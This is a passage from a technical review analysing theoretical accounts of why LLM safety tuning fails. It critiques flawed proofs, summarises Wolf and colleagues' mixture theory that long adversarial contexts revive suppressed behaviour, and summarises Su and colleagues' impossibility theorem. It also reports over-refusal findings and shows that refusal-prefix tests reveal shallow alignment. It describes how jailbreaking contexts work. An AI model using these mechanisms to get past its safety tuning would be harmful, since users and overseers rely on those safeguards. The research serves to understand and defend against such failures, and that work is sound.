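Here θ denotes the network's parameters. $L_{\text{align}}$ is low when the model gives the responses that tuning favours, R penalises departures from the pretrained model, and γ ≥ 0 sets the strength of the penalty. For SFT, R is the squared distance between the new parameters and the pretrained ones. For RLHF, it is the KL divergence from the reference model, averaged over the tuning prompts. DPO has no separate penalty because the reference model in its loss has the same effect.

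The aligned region $X_{\text{align}}$ contains the inputs that result from putting raw text into the form used for tuning, chiefly by wrapping it in a chat template. The rest of the pretraining distribution is $X_{\text{unalign}}$. Lemma 1 states that the aligned region covers only part of the pretraining support. Lemma 2 states that the gradient of the safety loss vanishes outside the aligned region. Theorem 1 then gives the two-branch formula:

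$$P_{\text{tuned}}(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} P_{\text{pre}}(y \mid x)\, e^{A(x,y) - \gamma D(x,y)} / Z(x) & \text{if } x \in X_{\text{align}} \\ P_{\text{pre}}(y \mid x)\, e^{-\gamma D(x,y)} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A(x,y) is large for responses that tuning favours, and D(x,y) measures deviation from pretraining. Theorem 2 uses the formula to give an upper bound on harm inside the region and a lower bound outside it.

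The formula predicts that the rate of harmful answers jumps abruptly at the edge of the region, with no intermediate rates. In the earlier three-response example, the base model answers harmfully 60% of the time. If A is 4 for the two acceptable responses and 0 for the harmful one, and D is 0, the tuned model answers harmfully 2.7% of the time inside the region and 60% of the time outside it.

### A coverage gap that follows from the definitions

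The proof of Lemma 1 defines $X_{\text{unalign}}$ as the unaligned part of the pretraining distribution, so the two regions cannot overlap, and the aligned region is strictly smaller than the whole whenever $X_{\text{unalign}}$ is non-empty. Lian and colleagues add that tuning data often amounts to less than 0.1% of the pretraining text, follows a special format and leaves out harmful material. These observations are reasonable, but every machine learning system receives inputs that differ from its training data, and people use such systems because they often work on those inputs too.

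The lemma also assumes that pretraining text includes templated conversations. But some templates use marker tokens that developers reserve for chat, so the pretraining text may contain no such conversations. In that case, the base model is already extrapolating when it responds to templated prompts.

### Where the training signal comes from

The gradient of a loss lists how fast the loss changes as each parameter changes, and training moves the parameters a small step against it. Lemma 2 bounds the gradient of the safety loss:

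$$G \le \epsilon \sqrt{q}$$

G is meant to be the root mean square size of the gradient over inputs drawn from the pretraining distribution, q is the share of aligned inputs in that distribution, and ε is the gradient's largest size on aligned inputs. If q is 0.1%, the bound is about 0.03ε. In the proof, unaligned inputs contribute nothing to the gradient because they never occur in the tuning data. The proof therefore integrates the squared gradient over all inputs and sets the part from unaligned inputs to zero.

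That integral does not make sense as written. $L_{\text{align}}(\theta)$ is already an average over the tuning data, so its gradient is a single vector that does not depend on the prompt $x$. The root mean square of a constant is the constant itself, so the factor $\sqrt{q}$ shouldn't be there.

Replacing the gradient with each input's contribution to it repairs the lemma. The bound then holds, but it only describes where the training signal comes from. The model uses the same parameters for every input, so a parameter change that comes mostly from some inputs can still affect its behaviour on others.

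Lian and colleagues also define a ratio η(x), the size of the safety gradient divided by γ times the size of the penalty's gradient. They claim that η(x) approaches zero as x leaves the aligned region, and that this makes the model revert to pretrained behaviour. The expression for η(x) contains no x either. At the minimum that defines $\theta_{\text{align}}$, the safety gradient and the scaled penalty gradient must cancel, so the ratio is exactly 1 unless both are zero. A deployed model has fixed parameters and computes no gradients while it answers, so an imbalance between gradients cannot make it revert.

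The argument also implies that the model should revert on any new question in the correct template, because a question that was not in the tuning data contributes nothing to the gradient either. Yet the tuned Llama-2-7B that Qi and colleagues tested gave no harmful output on 330 harmful instructions, and it is very unlikely that its developers had tuned it on all of them.

The penalty does not behave as the theory assumes. Lian and colleagues say that its gradient persists everywhere, but their RLHF penalty is averaged over the same tuning prompts as the reward. If the reward's influence stops at the edge of the tuning data, so does the penalty's. The SFT penalty does not depend on the prompt, and its gradient is nonzero once the parameters have moved, but for the same reason it weakens the effect of tuning inside the aligned region as well as outside.

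### How the outside branch loses its safety term

The derivation of the inside branch is sound for a single prompt with A and D fixed. It minimises the expected value of −A + γD plus a KL penalty, which leads to exponential reweighting, as already described. However, it does this separately for each prompt, as if the response distribution for one prompt could change without affecting any other.

For the outside branch, Lian and colleagues set A to zero, citing Lemma 2. Lemma 2 doesn't support this, so A = 0 is an assumption. It is also the same as the conclusion, because removing the safety term from the model's probabilities means that safety tuning had no effect on them.

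The paper also approximates the normalising constant as one, and elsewhere assumes that D is never negative. With γ above zero, the outside branch then sums to one only if D is zero for every response the base model can give. If γD were 0.5 for each response, the probabilities would sum to 0.61. The outside branch is therefore either the base model's distribution or not a probability distribution, so the fair reading is $P_{\text{tuned}} = P_{\text{pre}}$.

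The supplement also makes a geometric argument, which suggests that safety decays as an input moves away from the aligned inputs, modelled as a smooth surface in a continuous space. The proposed expression for the rate of decay contains the length of the gradient of the distance to the surface. With ordinary distances, that length is 1 at every point off the surface, because moving one unit directly away always adds one unit of distance. The expression therefore gives no reason to expect safety to weaken as the distance grows.

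### The risk bounds

Theorem 2 defines the risk on a prompt as the expected harmfulness of the response, on a scale from 0 to 1. For aligned inputs it claims that

$$\text{risk}(x) \le \exp\!\big( -\mathbb{E}[A] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[D] \big)$$

where the averages are over the tuned model's responses. The proof sets the harmfulness of each response equal to exp(−A + γD), so harm becomes whatever the formula already penalises. It then applies Jensen's inequality, which relates the average of an exponential to the exponential of an average. The proof quotes the inequality correctly, as $e^{-\mathbb{E}[X]} \le \mathbb{E}[e^{-X}]$, and in the next step uses it backwards.

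In the three-response example, the tuned model behaves acceptably 97.3% of the time inside the region, so the average of A is 3.89 and the claimed upper bound on risk is 2.0%. The actual risk exceeds this bound under either definition of harmfulness. It is 4.5% if harmfulness is exp(−A), as in the proof, and 2.7% if harmfulness is 1 for the harmful answer and 0 otherwise.

The theorem also gives a cruder bound that uses the smallest A and the largest D in place of averages. This one holds for the proof's definition of harm, because an average can't exceed its maximum. In the example, the smallest A is zero, so the bound is 100%.

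For inputs outside the region, Lian and colleagues claim a lower bound:

$$\text{risk}(x) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\max\!\big( R_{\text{pre}} - \gamma\, \Delta\, \Omega,\; 0 \big)$$

$R_{\text{pre}}$ is the base model's risk, Δ is the farthest the parameters have moved, and Ω is the typical size of the penalty's gradient. The supplement states this bound without deriving it, and it cannot be right in general. If γ = 0, which the framework allows, and the base model's risk is 0.7, the bound implies that every tuned model has a risk of at least 0.35 on every unaligned input, however far training moved its parameters. A model that had learned to refuse everything would violate that. The bound also shrinks as γ grows, whereas Lian and colleagues conclude that a larger γ preserves more harmful potential.

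A correct bound is available from Pinsker's inequality, a standard result that limits how much two distributions can disagree about any event when their KL divergence is small:

$$\text{risk}_{\text{tuned}}(x) \;\ge\; \text{risk}_{\text{pre}}(x) - \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_{\text{tuned}}(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, P_{\text{pre}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)}$$

If the base model's risk on a prompt is 0.7 and the divergence between the base and tuned models there is 0.02 nats, the tuned model's risk is at least 0.6. This kind of bound holds for every prompt, inside or outside any region. But applying it to an unfamiliar prompt requires knowing the divergence on that prompt, and the main question is whether tuning changes that divergence.

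### A small model that transfers to prompts it never saw

To refute the step from "no training signal" to "reversion", it is enough to find one model that has the former without the latter. Suppose a model either refuses or complies, and the log-odds of refusing prompt x are

$$\ln \frac{p(x)}{1 - p(x)} = s_0 + w \cdot \phi(x)$$

Here φ(x) is a vector of prompt features, fixed by pretraining and scaled to unit length. The weights w start at zero, and $s_0$ is −2.20, so the base model refuses each prompt with probability 10%.

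Now train it to refuse a single prompt $x_1$. Each gradient step with learning rate η changes the weights by

$$\Delta w = \eta\,\big(1 - p(x_1)\big)\,\phi(x_1)$$

Training on $x_1$ can only move the weights along $\phi(x_1)$. A step therefore changes the log-odds of refusing any other prompt $x'$ by the change at $x_1$ times the similarity $\phi(x_1) \cdot \phi(x')$, which is 1 for identical features and 0 for unrelated ones. Raising the refusal rate at $x_1$ from 10% to 95% increases the log-odds there by 5.14, from −2.20 to 2.94.

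| Similarity to the trained prompt | Change in log-odds | Refusal rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the trained prompt) | +5.14 | 95% |
| 0.6 | +3.09 | 71% |
| 0.3 | +1.54 | 34% |
| 0 | 0 | 10% |
| −0.2 | −1.03 | 4% |

No unseen prompt contributed to the gradient at any step. All of them satisfy the premise of the repaired Lemma 2, but the model returns to its pretrained behaviour only on the prompt with zero similarity. On the prompt with negative similarity, it ends up less safe than the base model, which neither branch of the formula allows.

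The example also fits the framework of Lian and colleagues exactly. If R is half the squared length of w, and γ is about 0.0097, the model that refuses $x_1$ 95% of the time minimises their loss. That loss includes a penalty that pulls the parameters towards their pretrained values, but the penalty does not make the model's behaviour on unseen prompts revert.

Similarities to several tuning prompts add up. Suppose the tuning set contains five prompts with unrelated features, and training brings each to 95% refusal. A new prompt with similarity 0.3 to each of the five gains 7.7 in log-odds, so the model refuses it 99.6% of the time, more often than any prompt it trained on. This is desirable if the new prompt is harmful, but a model that refuses harmless prompts because they share some vocabulary with harmful ones is too cautious to be useful.

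### Similarity in real networks

Over one small training step, a real network behaves as if its features were fixed, although they are not. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) derives how a step on one example changes the model's prediction on another. To first order in the learning rate, the change is a product of three factors: the gap between the model's prediction and the target on the trained example, a term that depends on the model's current prediction on the other example, and a matrix of inner products between the gradients of the model's scores on the two inputs. This matrix is called the empirical neural tangent kernel, and in the small model above it is the feature similarity.

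*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis that develops the same analysis, illustrates it with handwritten digits. A training step on an image of a 4 made a network more likely to label an image of a 9 as a 4, but hardly changed its prediction for an image of a 0. The kernel's size changed a lot during training, but the ranking of which digits influenced which stayed fairly stable.

Whether these similarities can be treated as fixed throughout fine-tuning is an empirical question. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested this on 14 language tasks and found that treating them as fixed often described training well when the task was phrased as filling in a missing word. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports that a language model's kernel changes during fine-tuning but its directional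 structure stays remarkably stable. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an upper bound on the distance between a fine-tuned model and its linear approximation, assuming the fine-tuned model stays close to the pretrained one. Long reinforcement learning runs may well violate that assumption, so the small model is a better guide to light safety tuning than to the heaviest recipes of 2026.

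Over-refusal, or refusing harmless requests that look harmful, gives the most direct evidence that similarity matters for safety tuning in particular. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three open base models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. After training, the two larger models refused over 90% of harmful test prompts. But the models also refused more than 20% of harmless prompts like "How to kill a python process". Even for ordinary prompts, such as a question about how hurricanes form, the smallest model's probability of refusing rose to about 10% during the early and middle stages of training.

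Lu and colleagues then measured the kernel between groups of 25 prompts. It was high between the harmful prompts and the harmless lookalikes, and stayed high throughout training. (They computed it only for the first token of the response and recorded only its overall size, which has no sign, so the measurement could not have detected negative similarity.)

They also changed the similarity by training the network's earlier layers, before safety tuning, to represent harmful prompts and harmless lookalikes differently. The same safety tuning then produced fewer refusals of harmless prompts and kept most of its effect on harmful ones. This is better evidence than a correlation because they directly changed the quantity identified by the theory. XSTest, one of their five over-refusal benchmarks, also supplied the 250 harmless prompts for the extra training stage, so the other four are the fairer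 test.

The effect seems to be graded. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), tuned models refused harmless prompts less often as rewording made them less like the harmful queries in the training data. The small model predicts this gradual decline, which a sharp boundary at the edge of the tuning data would not produce.

All of these prompts were ordinary instructions, so Lian and colleagues could reply that the prompts lie inside the aligned region. That would defend the formula but not the proof, which relies only on a prompt being absent from the tuning data. They would also need separate evidence that the template marks the region's boundary. The theory doesn't explain why similarity should matter so much between two templated prompts but not at all once the template is missing.

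Research on forgetting also shows that fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour on tasks it never included. If a fine-tuned model were identical to its base model wherever the new data did not reach, it could not lose old skills. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that models do lose them, and that the loss depends on how far fine-tuning moves the model from its base on the new task, measured by KL divergence. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a looser relationship, with a correlation of 0.52 across models, methods and datasets, and some cases where a larger divergence did not go with more forgetting. These findings do not show that safety transfers, because a model can change on an unfamiliar prompt without becoming any safer there.

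### When the model really would revert

Li and colleagues' theory of RLHF contains a correct version of the claim. In their model, which reweights fixed features, the gradient equals a covariance matrix of the features seen in training multiplied by the remaining error in the weights. Training that starts from zero therefore keeps the weights within the span of the tuning prompts' features. If the features that distinguish a new prompt's possible responses have no component in this span, the trained model gives those responses the same probabilities as the reference model does.

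Under the coverage assumption of Li and colleagues, whatever lies outside the span is negligible once there are enough tuning prompts. Lian and colleagues in effect assume that everything lies outside the span for inputs beyond the aligned region. Both assumptions concern how a network represents inputs, and neither follows from the tuning objective.

The claim is therefore conditional. If the parameter changes made by tuning don't affect the model's response to a prompt, the tuned model responds to that prompt as it did before tuning. This condition would hold if the gradients for prompts outside the region were orthogonal to those for prompts inside it. It is implausible that this is exactly true of a real network, but it could be nearly true for some inputs, such as text in a format that the network processes very differently from chat.

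Reversion can also happen because the developer trains for it. InstructGPT's pretraining mix, for example, trained the model to continue ordinary text much as the base model would. In the small model, suppose the developer trains $x_1$ to 95% refusal and also trains a second prompt, with similarity 0.6, to stay at 10%. Weights only 25% longer than before can meet both targets. The model then reverts on the second prompt despite the shared features, because it received a training signal there. Lian and colleagues instead attribute reversion to the absence of a signal, but both mechanisms could produce a similar boundary.

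In their experiments, aligned models gave harmful responses to inputs constructed to fall outside the template. These results are consistent with the formula but do not establish it, because models would also fail on some of these inputs if safety tuning transferred only partially, and the reported results include no base models for comparison.

A better test would measure how tuning changes the log-odds of refusal on many inputs at increasing distances from the tuning data, and would test the base model on the same inputs in the same format. The two-branch formula predicts a constant change up to the boundary and no change beyond it. The small model predicts a change proportional to similarity. Experiments that tune in one language and test in others come close to this design, but they vary language instead of format.

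The content of the failures matters as well as their number. A model that has reverted to its base should ramble and change the subject, as base models do. If it instead gives a direct, tidy answer to a harmful question outside the template and then stops, as an assistant would, it has kept much of its tuned behaviour and lost only the refusal.

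## The model as a mixture of good and bad behaviour

A mixture model applies one formula to every context, whereas the two-branch formula divides inputs into those where safety tuning works and those where it does not. It treats the tuned model as a blend of a well-behaved and an ill-behaved text generator, with a small weight on the ill-behaved one. When the context contains text typical of the ill-behaved generator, that generator's weight rises, so the model can behave well in most contexts and badly in a few. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) built a theory called Behavior Expectation Bounds on this idea. They proved that, under certain assumptions, there is always some context that brings the bad behaviour back, however rare tuning has made it.

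### Two components and their weights

Wolf and colleagues consider one kind of behaviour at a time, such as politeness. They assume that every sentence has a true score for that behaviour, from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), and measure a model by the average score of the sentences it generates. A model that writes sentences scoring +1 with probability 0.95 and −1 with probability 0.05 has an average score of 0.90. Adding a context can change this average.

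They write the model's distribution over whole texts as

$$P(s) = \alpha\, P_-(s) + (1-\alpha)\, P_+(s)$$

where $P_-$ is the ill-behaved component, $P_+$ the well-behaved one, and α the weight of $P_-$ before any context. In this account, safety tuning lowers α and leaves both components as they were. Exponential reweighting would do exactly this if every text clearly belonged to one component and the reward depended only on which one. With a reward difference of 1, a KL penalty of β ≈ 0.145 would lower the odds of $P_-$ a thousandfold.

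Once the model has read a context s, the weight of the ill-behaved component changes to

$$w(s) = \frac{\alpha\, P_-(s)}{\alpha\, P_-(s) + (1-\alpha)\, P_+(s)}$$

This is Bayes' rule, and it is simpler in terms of log-odds:

$$\ln \frac{w(s)}{1-w(s)} = \ln\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} + \ln \frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}$$

The last term is the evidence in the context, measured in nats.

Suppose α is 0.001 and each sentence of context is about 2.7 times as probable under $P_-$ as under $P_+$, which is one nat of evidence. The log-odds start at −6.9, so reaching even odds takes 6.9 nats, or about seven sentences. If further tuning lowers α to one in a million, reaching even odds takes 13.8 nats, or about 14 sentences, only seven more than before.

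| Sentences of context | Weight of $P_-$ if α = 0.001 | Weight of $P_-$ if α = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 3 | 2.0% | 0.002% |
| 7 | 52% | 0.11% |
| 10 | 96% | 2.2% |
| 14 | 99.9% | 55% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 99.8% |

A sentence more typical of the well-behaved component lowers the weight of $P_-$, so a context that includes such sentences must be longer to raise that weight as much as a context without them.

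### The theorem and its extensions

The main theorem requires the two components to remain distinguishable. For contexts of any length that $P_-$ might generate, the KL divergence of its next sentence from that of $P_+$ must on average exceed some constant b. (Wolf and colleagues call this β-distinguishability, but β already stands for the KL penalty here.) The expected score of $P_-$ must also stay at or below some negative number c after every context. Theorem 1 then states that, for any ε above zero, some context brings the whole model's expected score below c + ε, and that its length in sentences is

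$$\frac{1}{b}\left( \ln\frac{1}{\alpha} + \ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \ln 4 \right)$$

The proof adds up the evidence from each sentence. If each sentence supplies more than b nats on average, n sentences supply more than nb nats on average, so at least one text of n sentences must supply that much. A lemma then shows that the model's expected score differs from that of $P_-$ by at most $2(1-\alpha)/\alpha$ times $P_+(s)/P_-(s)$, so the gap shrinks exponentially as evidence accumulates. With α = 0.001, b = 1 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 10.6 sentences, and lowering α to one in a million raises this to 17.5.

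Three further theorems cover common safeguards and settings. One concerns a protective prefix, such as a system message asking for good behaviour. The prefix provides evidence for $P_+$ that the later context must outweigh, so the required length of that context grows in proportion to the length of the prefix. The theorem assumes an upper limit on the average evidence per sentence and a condition called σ-similarity, which keeps the variance of the evidence over n sentences below nσ². With the values that Wolf and colleagues estimated for one trait, a ten-sentence prefix adds about 20 sentences to a bound that holds with 90% probability.

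In a conversation, the model's own replies become part of the context. Early replies probably come from the well-behaved component, and each one makes the next more likely to be good. The user must therefore write more text than in a single prompt for the guarantee to hold, but the amount is still finite.

Best-of-n sampling adds ln n to the evidence required. If the selector always picks a good response when there is one, sampling fails only when all n responses come from $P_-$. In the example with α = 0.001, a single response is bad 96% of the time after ten sentences, but the best of 100 is bad only 1.2% of the time. After fifteen sentences, the best of 100 is bad 97% of the time.

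### What the assumptions require

Any distribution can be split into two components, so the mixture equation has no content without the conditions the theory places on those components. Wolf and colleagues point out that one can sort the sources of the training text into two groups and let each group define a component. One could even set both components equal to the whole model, and then no context would ever shift the weights.

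Distinguishability has to hold at every length, but further sentences might eventually stop helping to tell the components apart. Suppose a context can supply at most 10 nats of evidence in total. With α at one in a million, the weight of $P_-$ never rises above 2.2%. In an appendix, Wolf and colleagues relax the condition by letting the divergence per sentence shrink as a power of the length, provided that the total still grows without limit. The required context still exists under this condition, but it is longer.

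For α to be positive, bad behaviour must not only be possible but also become likely to continue once it has begun. If a model misbehaves in each sentence with probability 1%, whatever came before, no context makes bad behaviour more likely. The theorem does not apply to this model because the probability of n consecutive bad sentences is 0.01 to the power n, which eventually falls below any fixed positive α times the probability under a component that keeps misbehaving. The fact that reweighting never reduces a response's probability to zero is therefore not enough to establish the theorem's premise. Training a model to recover after a bad start would directly undermine the assumption that bad behaviour becomes likely to continue, whereas lowering α would leave that assumption in place.

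The model follows Bayes' rule exactly if the components are defined by splitting its distribution over whole texts. If researchers choose the components in advance, for example by using a separately trained model as $P_-$, they have to test whether the rule holds. The evidence a prompt provides for one component over the other depends on the probability each gives to the user's words. Supervised fine-tuning normally leaves those words out of its loss, so it changes these probabilities only as a side effect.

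### Early measurements on Llama 2

Wolf and colleagues tested the theory on Llama 2 13B chat, a tuned model from 2023. Nobody can extract a true component from a language model, so in its place they used copies fine-tuned to show the opposite of a desired trait such as agreeableness. One copy differed from the original chat model by at least about 20 nats at every context length they tried, as distinguishability requires.

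In a second experiment, they measured the divergence between another copy and the chat model as both were given longer and longer contexts displaying the bad trait. The divergence fell roughly linearly over the first three sentences and approached zero. The chat model's answers turned bad at about the same context length, and a protective system message delayed this change by about one sentence.

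They estimated ln(1/α) from the starting height of this line and b from its slope. Across behaviours, their estimates of ln(1/α) ranged from 18 to 30, which would put α between about one in 66 million and one in ten trillion. They call these values approximate because the fine-tuned copy is not a true component and the formula behind the line is only an upper bound.

A more basic problem is that the estimates of α are too high. In a true mixture, P(s) is never less than α times $P_-(s)$, so the divergence summed over all sentences cannot exceed ln(1/α). A divergence that starts at ln(1/α) for the estimated α and falls in a straight line to zero over three sentences sums to twice that starting value. The real α, if the copy is a component at all, can therefore be no larger than the square of the estimate. The straight-line fall also doesn't fit a mixture with steady evidence. In the worked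 example, the divergence would stay near 1 nat for about six sentences and then drop. The experiment shows that a chat model can come to match the behaviour in its context within a few sentences, but it does not establish that the model is a mixture of two fixed parts.

Wolf and colleagues also ran the test on the pretrained version of Llama 2 13B and estimated a b of 1 to 2 nats, about a fifth of the chat model's. They took this as a hint that RLHF lowers the weight of bad behaviour but makes it more distinguishable, though they left the idea as an open conjecture. If tuning lowered α from 0.001 to one in a million while raising b from 1 to 5, the context needed for even odds would shrink from 6.9 sentences to 2.8. The evidence for such an effect is weak because the contexts for the two models were formatted differently, the slope may not measure b, and the pretrained model misbehaved sooner,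 after a single sentence.

### Does tuning change only the weight?

The most direct test compares a model before and after tuning. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) derives the curve that an ideal Bayesian learner would follow as examples of a behaviour accumulate in its context. The curve has separate parameters for the prior weight of each behaviour and the probabilities within it, so fitting the curve before and after tuning can show which of them changed.

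They first trained small transformers on artificial text from five known generators, then tuned them towards one of the five. Small amounts of supervised fine-tuning mostly shifted the priors. Larger amounts also changed the components, lowering the model's probabilities for typical text from the other four generators. DPO changed the components more than supervised fine-tuning did, and even made the model worse at predicting text from the generator it was tuned towards.

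Arora and colleagues then compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The tuned version had a lower prior for harmful behaviour, but with enough examples the fitted weight of that behaviour approached its maximum in both versions. They concluded that real instruction tuning only changes the prior. Their toy results suggest that this may hold just for light tuning, and they mention the small amount of compute used for instruction tuning as a possible explanation.

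The fitted parameters also depend on the Bayesian curve being the right one. Across seven instruction-tuned models of 1 to 405 billion parameters, three curves with no Bayesian basis had average errors between 0.160 and 0.168, about the same as the Bayesian curve's 0.163. The Bayesian curve extrapolated better on the artificial data. When fitted to the first 5% of each curve, it predicted the rest with an error of 0.049, compared with 0.062 for the best alternative. Arora and colleagues say that their results are compatible with Bayesian learning but do not prove it.

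Other kinds of training may damage the components themselves. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that fine-tuning on harmful data both shifts weight between a model's characters and weakens the model's ability to keep them distinct.

### Does evidence add up as the theory assumes?

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, measured how the probability of persona-matching answers changes as a context fills with up to 128 examples. They used yes-or-no questions about five traits that tuning normally suppresses. The log-odds of persona-matching answers grew approximately as a power of the number of examples, with an exponent below one, so each additional example raised them by less. On data held out from fitting, the fitted model's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with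 the behaviour of Llama 3.1 8B, and the result was similar for a 70-billion-parameter language model.

If evidence accumulates more slowly, so that N sentences supply √N nats instead of N, reaching even odds takes 48 sentences at α = 0.001 and 191 at α = 0.000001. Lowering α a thousandfold then makes the required context four times as long, whereas steady accumulation would only double it. Square-root growth in evidence still satisfies the relaxed condition of Wolf and colleagues, so the theorem still holds, but tuning gives more protection than the simple model implies.

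Bigelow and colleagues also used activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activations. Within a moderate range, this shifted the log-odds by about the same amount at every context length, as a change in α would. Their results therefore support treating the prior and the evidence as separate terms. But they fitted the formula to averages over many contexts, so it could miss large differences between individual contexts.

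In simpler settings, models update roughly, but not exactly, as Bayesians. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, showed models sequences of biased coin flips and found that most of the models' errors came from badly calibrated priors rather than from the updates. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, tested the martingale property, which holds if a model's beliefs have no expected drift when it reads only its own sampled answers. When Llama 3.1 8B answered the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, its average probabilities shifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Kim and colleagues note that settling is necessary for the property but does not prove it. If the same drift occurs with harmful behaviour, exact Bayesian arithmetic is least reliable over the first few sentences, where the worked example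 relies on it most.

### A second impossibility theorem and a change to RLHF

In *Mission Impossible*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) reach a similar conclusion without assuming two components. They split each prompt into a concept (the information requested) and a query (the instruction around it). In "Tell me how to make a cake", cake-making is the concept and the rest is the query. They assume that the concept alone determines which responses are possible and that the query only changes their probabilities. They let an adversary change the query but not the concept.

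Their central assumption is that tuning never reduces a harmful response's probability to zero. Exponential reweighting has this property, although a sampling program may cut off very unlikely tokens. They treat each possible output distribution over n responses as a point in a geometric space called the probability simplex. A point lies in the harmful zone if its harmful responses have a total probability of at least p. The adversary can move the model's point a distance d towards that zone.

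Their theorem concerns a model drawn at random from those that training might produce. The probability that this model is in the harmful zone, or within the adversary's reach of it, is at least

$$1 - g\,\Big(1 - \Phi\big(a + d\sqrt{n-1}\big)\Big), \qquad a \approx \frac{H - 1 - (n-1)p}{\sqrt{(n-1)\,p\,(1-p)}}$$

H is the number of harmful responses and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The factor g is the highest density of the trained models, relative to a uniform distribution over the simplex, within the part of the safe zone that the adversary cannot reach.

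The bound is informative only when g is small. Take 1,001 possible responses, of which 20 are harmful, and a threshold p of 1%. Then a is 2.86, so nearly all of the simplex is in the harmful zone. But if d is zero, the bound drops to zero once g exceeds about 470. In a space with a thousand dimensions, models would be that dense if they were spread evenly over a copy of the simplex shrunk by only 0.6%. With d = 0.05, the copy would need to be shrunk by 1.2%. The theorem therefore guarantees failure only if training leaves models almost unconcentrated in the safe zone that is out of the adversary's reach, and safety tuning is meant to put them there. Much of the conclusion also comes from assuming that an adversary can always move distance d towards harm.

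Su and colleagues use the theory to motivate a change to RLHF, which they call E-RLHF. The usual KL penalty keeps the tuned model close to a reference model given the same prompt, even when the prompt is harmful and the reference tends to answer it. E-RLHF gives the reference model a safer version $x_s$ of each harmful prompt x, for example by adding a request to follow ethical standards. By the derivation of exponential reweighting, the optimum becomes

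$$P_{\text{tuned}}(y \mid x) = \frac{P_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x_s)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}$$

Suppose the request lowers the reference model's rate of harmful answers from 60% to 20%. With the rewards from the earlier three-response example and β = 0.25, the tuned model's rate falls from 2.7% to 0.46%. The model learns to respond without the request much as the reference model does with it.

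Su and colleagues tested a DPO version of the method on an open model, using GPT-3.5 to label the harmful prompts in the training data. On the HarmBench safety benchmark, the average rate of harmful output across eleven kinds of test prompt was 42.0% with ordinary DPO and 37.0% with the modified version. On 100 prompts from another benchmark, AdvBench, the rates were 28.4% and 20.9%. The modified version scored 6.6 on MT-Bench, a test of helpfulness, compared with 6.8 for ordinary DPO and 6.3 for the model before preference training. Using the safer version for harmless prompts as well made safety worse. The results support the idea that the reference distribution affects what tuning can achieve, but the gains are modest, and the experiments do not test the impossibility theorem.

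### Existence and frequency

Neither theorem gives the rate of failure in ordinary use. Wolf and colleagues prove that a context with the required effect exists. An appendix extends this to most sufficiently long texts typical of $P_-$, but people may rarely write such texts. The probability in Su and colleagues' theorem is over the models that training might produce, not over the prompts people send.

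The mixture model does allow a statement about frequency. Suppose contexts occur as often as the model's own distribution P would generate them. The average weight of the ill-behaved component is then

$$\sum_s P(s)\, w(s) = \sum_s \alpha\, P_-(s) = \alpha$$

at any context length. Since the average is α, at most a fraction 2α of contexts can raise the weight to one half or more. With α = 0.001, this is at most one context in 500, even though seven sentences of the wrong kind are enough to reach even odds. Lowering α to one in a million reduces the limit to one in 500,000. The same tuning that adds only seven sentences to the worst case can thus make ordinary failures a thousand times rarer.

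Real users do not write as the model would, so the limit does not directly apply to real use. If a kind of context is a hundred times as common in real use as under P, failures in that context could be a hundred times as common too. A developer therefore has to estimate the rate from actual or realistic queries. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) does this by measuring how likely each query in a test set is to produce the behaviour, then extrapolating from the riskiest queries to a much larger deployment. Deployment size matters because a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would occur about ten times in a hundred million. The forecasts work best if past queries resemble future ones, and developers can update the forecasts as queries change during deployment.

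## Safety tuning concentrated in the first words of a response

The boundary of the aligned region can fall within a single response as well as between prompts or contexts, which is where the formal accounts so far place it. Qi and colleagues call safety tuning shallow if it changes the base model's distribution mainly over the first few tokens of a response, just enough to produce a basic refusal.

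### What a refusal opening does to a base model

The tuned models that Qi and colleagues studied usually opened their refusals with the same few words. On the same 330 harmful instructions, spanning 11 categories, the tuned Llama-2-7B began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and a tuned Gemma 7B began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. The researchers then gave the base models refusal openings and had them generate the rest. The table gives the share of harmful outputs.

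| Opening supplied | Llama-2-7B, base | Gemma-7B, base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

On this test, a base model is nearly as safe as a tuned one when its response begins with a five-word refusal. In pretraining text, a refusal is rarely followed by the content refused. A tuned model could therefore get almost all of its measured safety by learning to open with a refusal and then continuing as it learned to in pretraining.

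To see whether tuned models do this, Qi and colleagues paired each instruction with a harmful answer. They fed the answer to the base and tuned models and measured the KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions at each position. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later in both model families. They argue that this underlies several known weaknesses of tuned models, because a response that starts differently from the tuned model's usual opening continues much as the base model's would.

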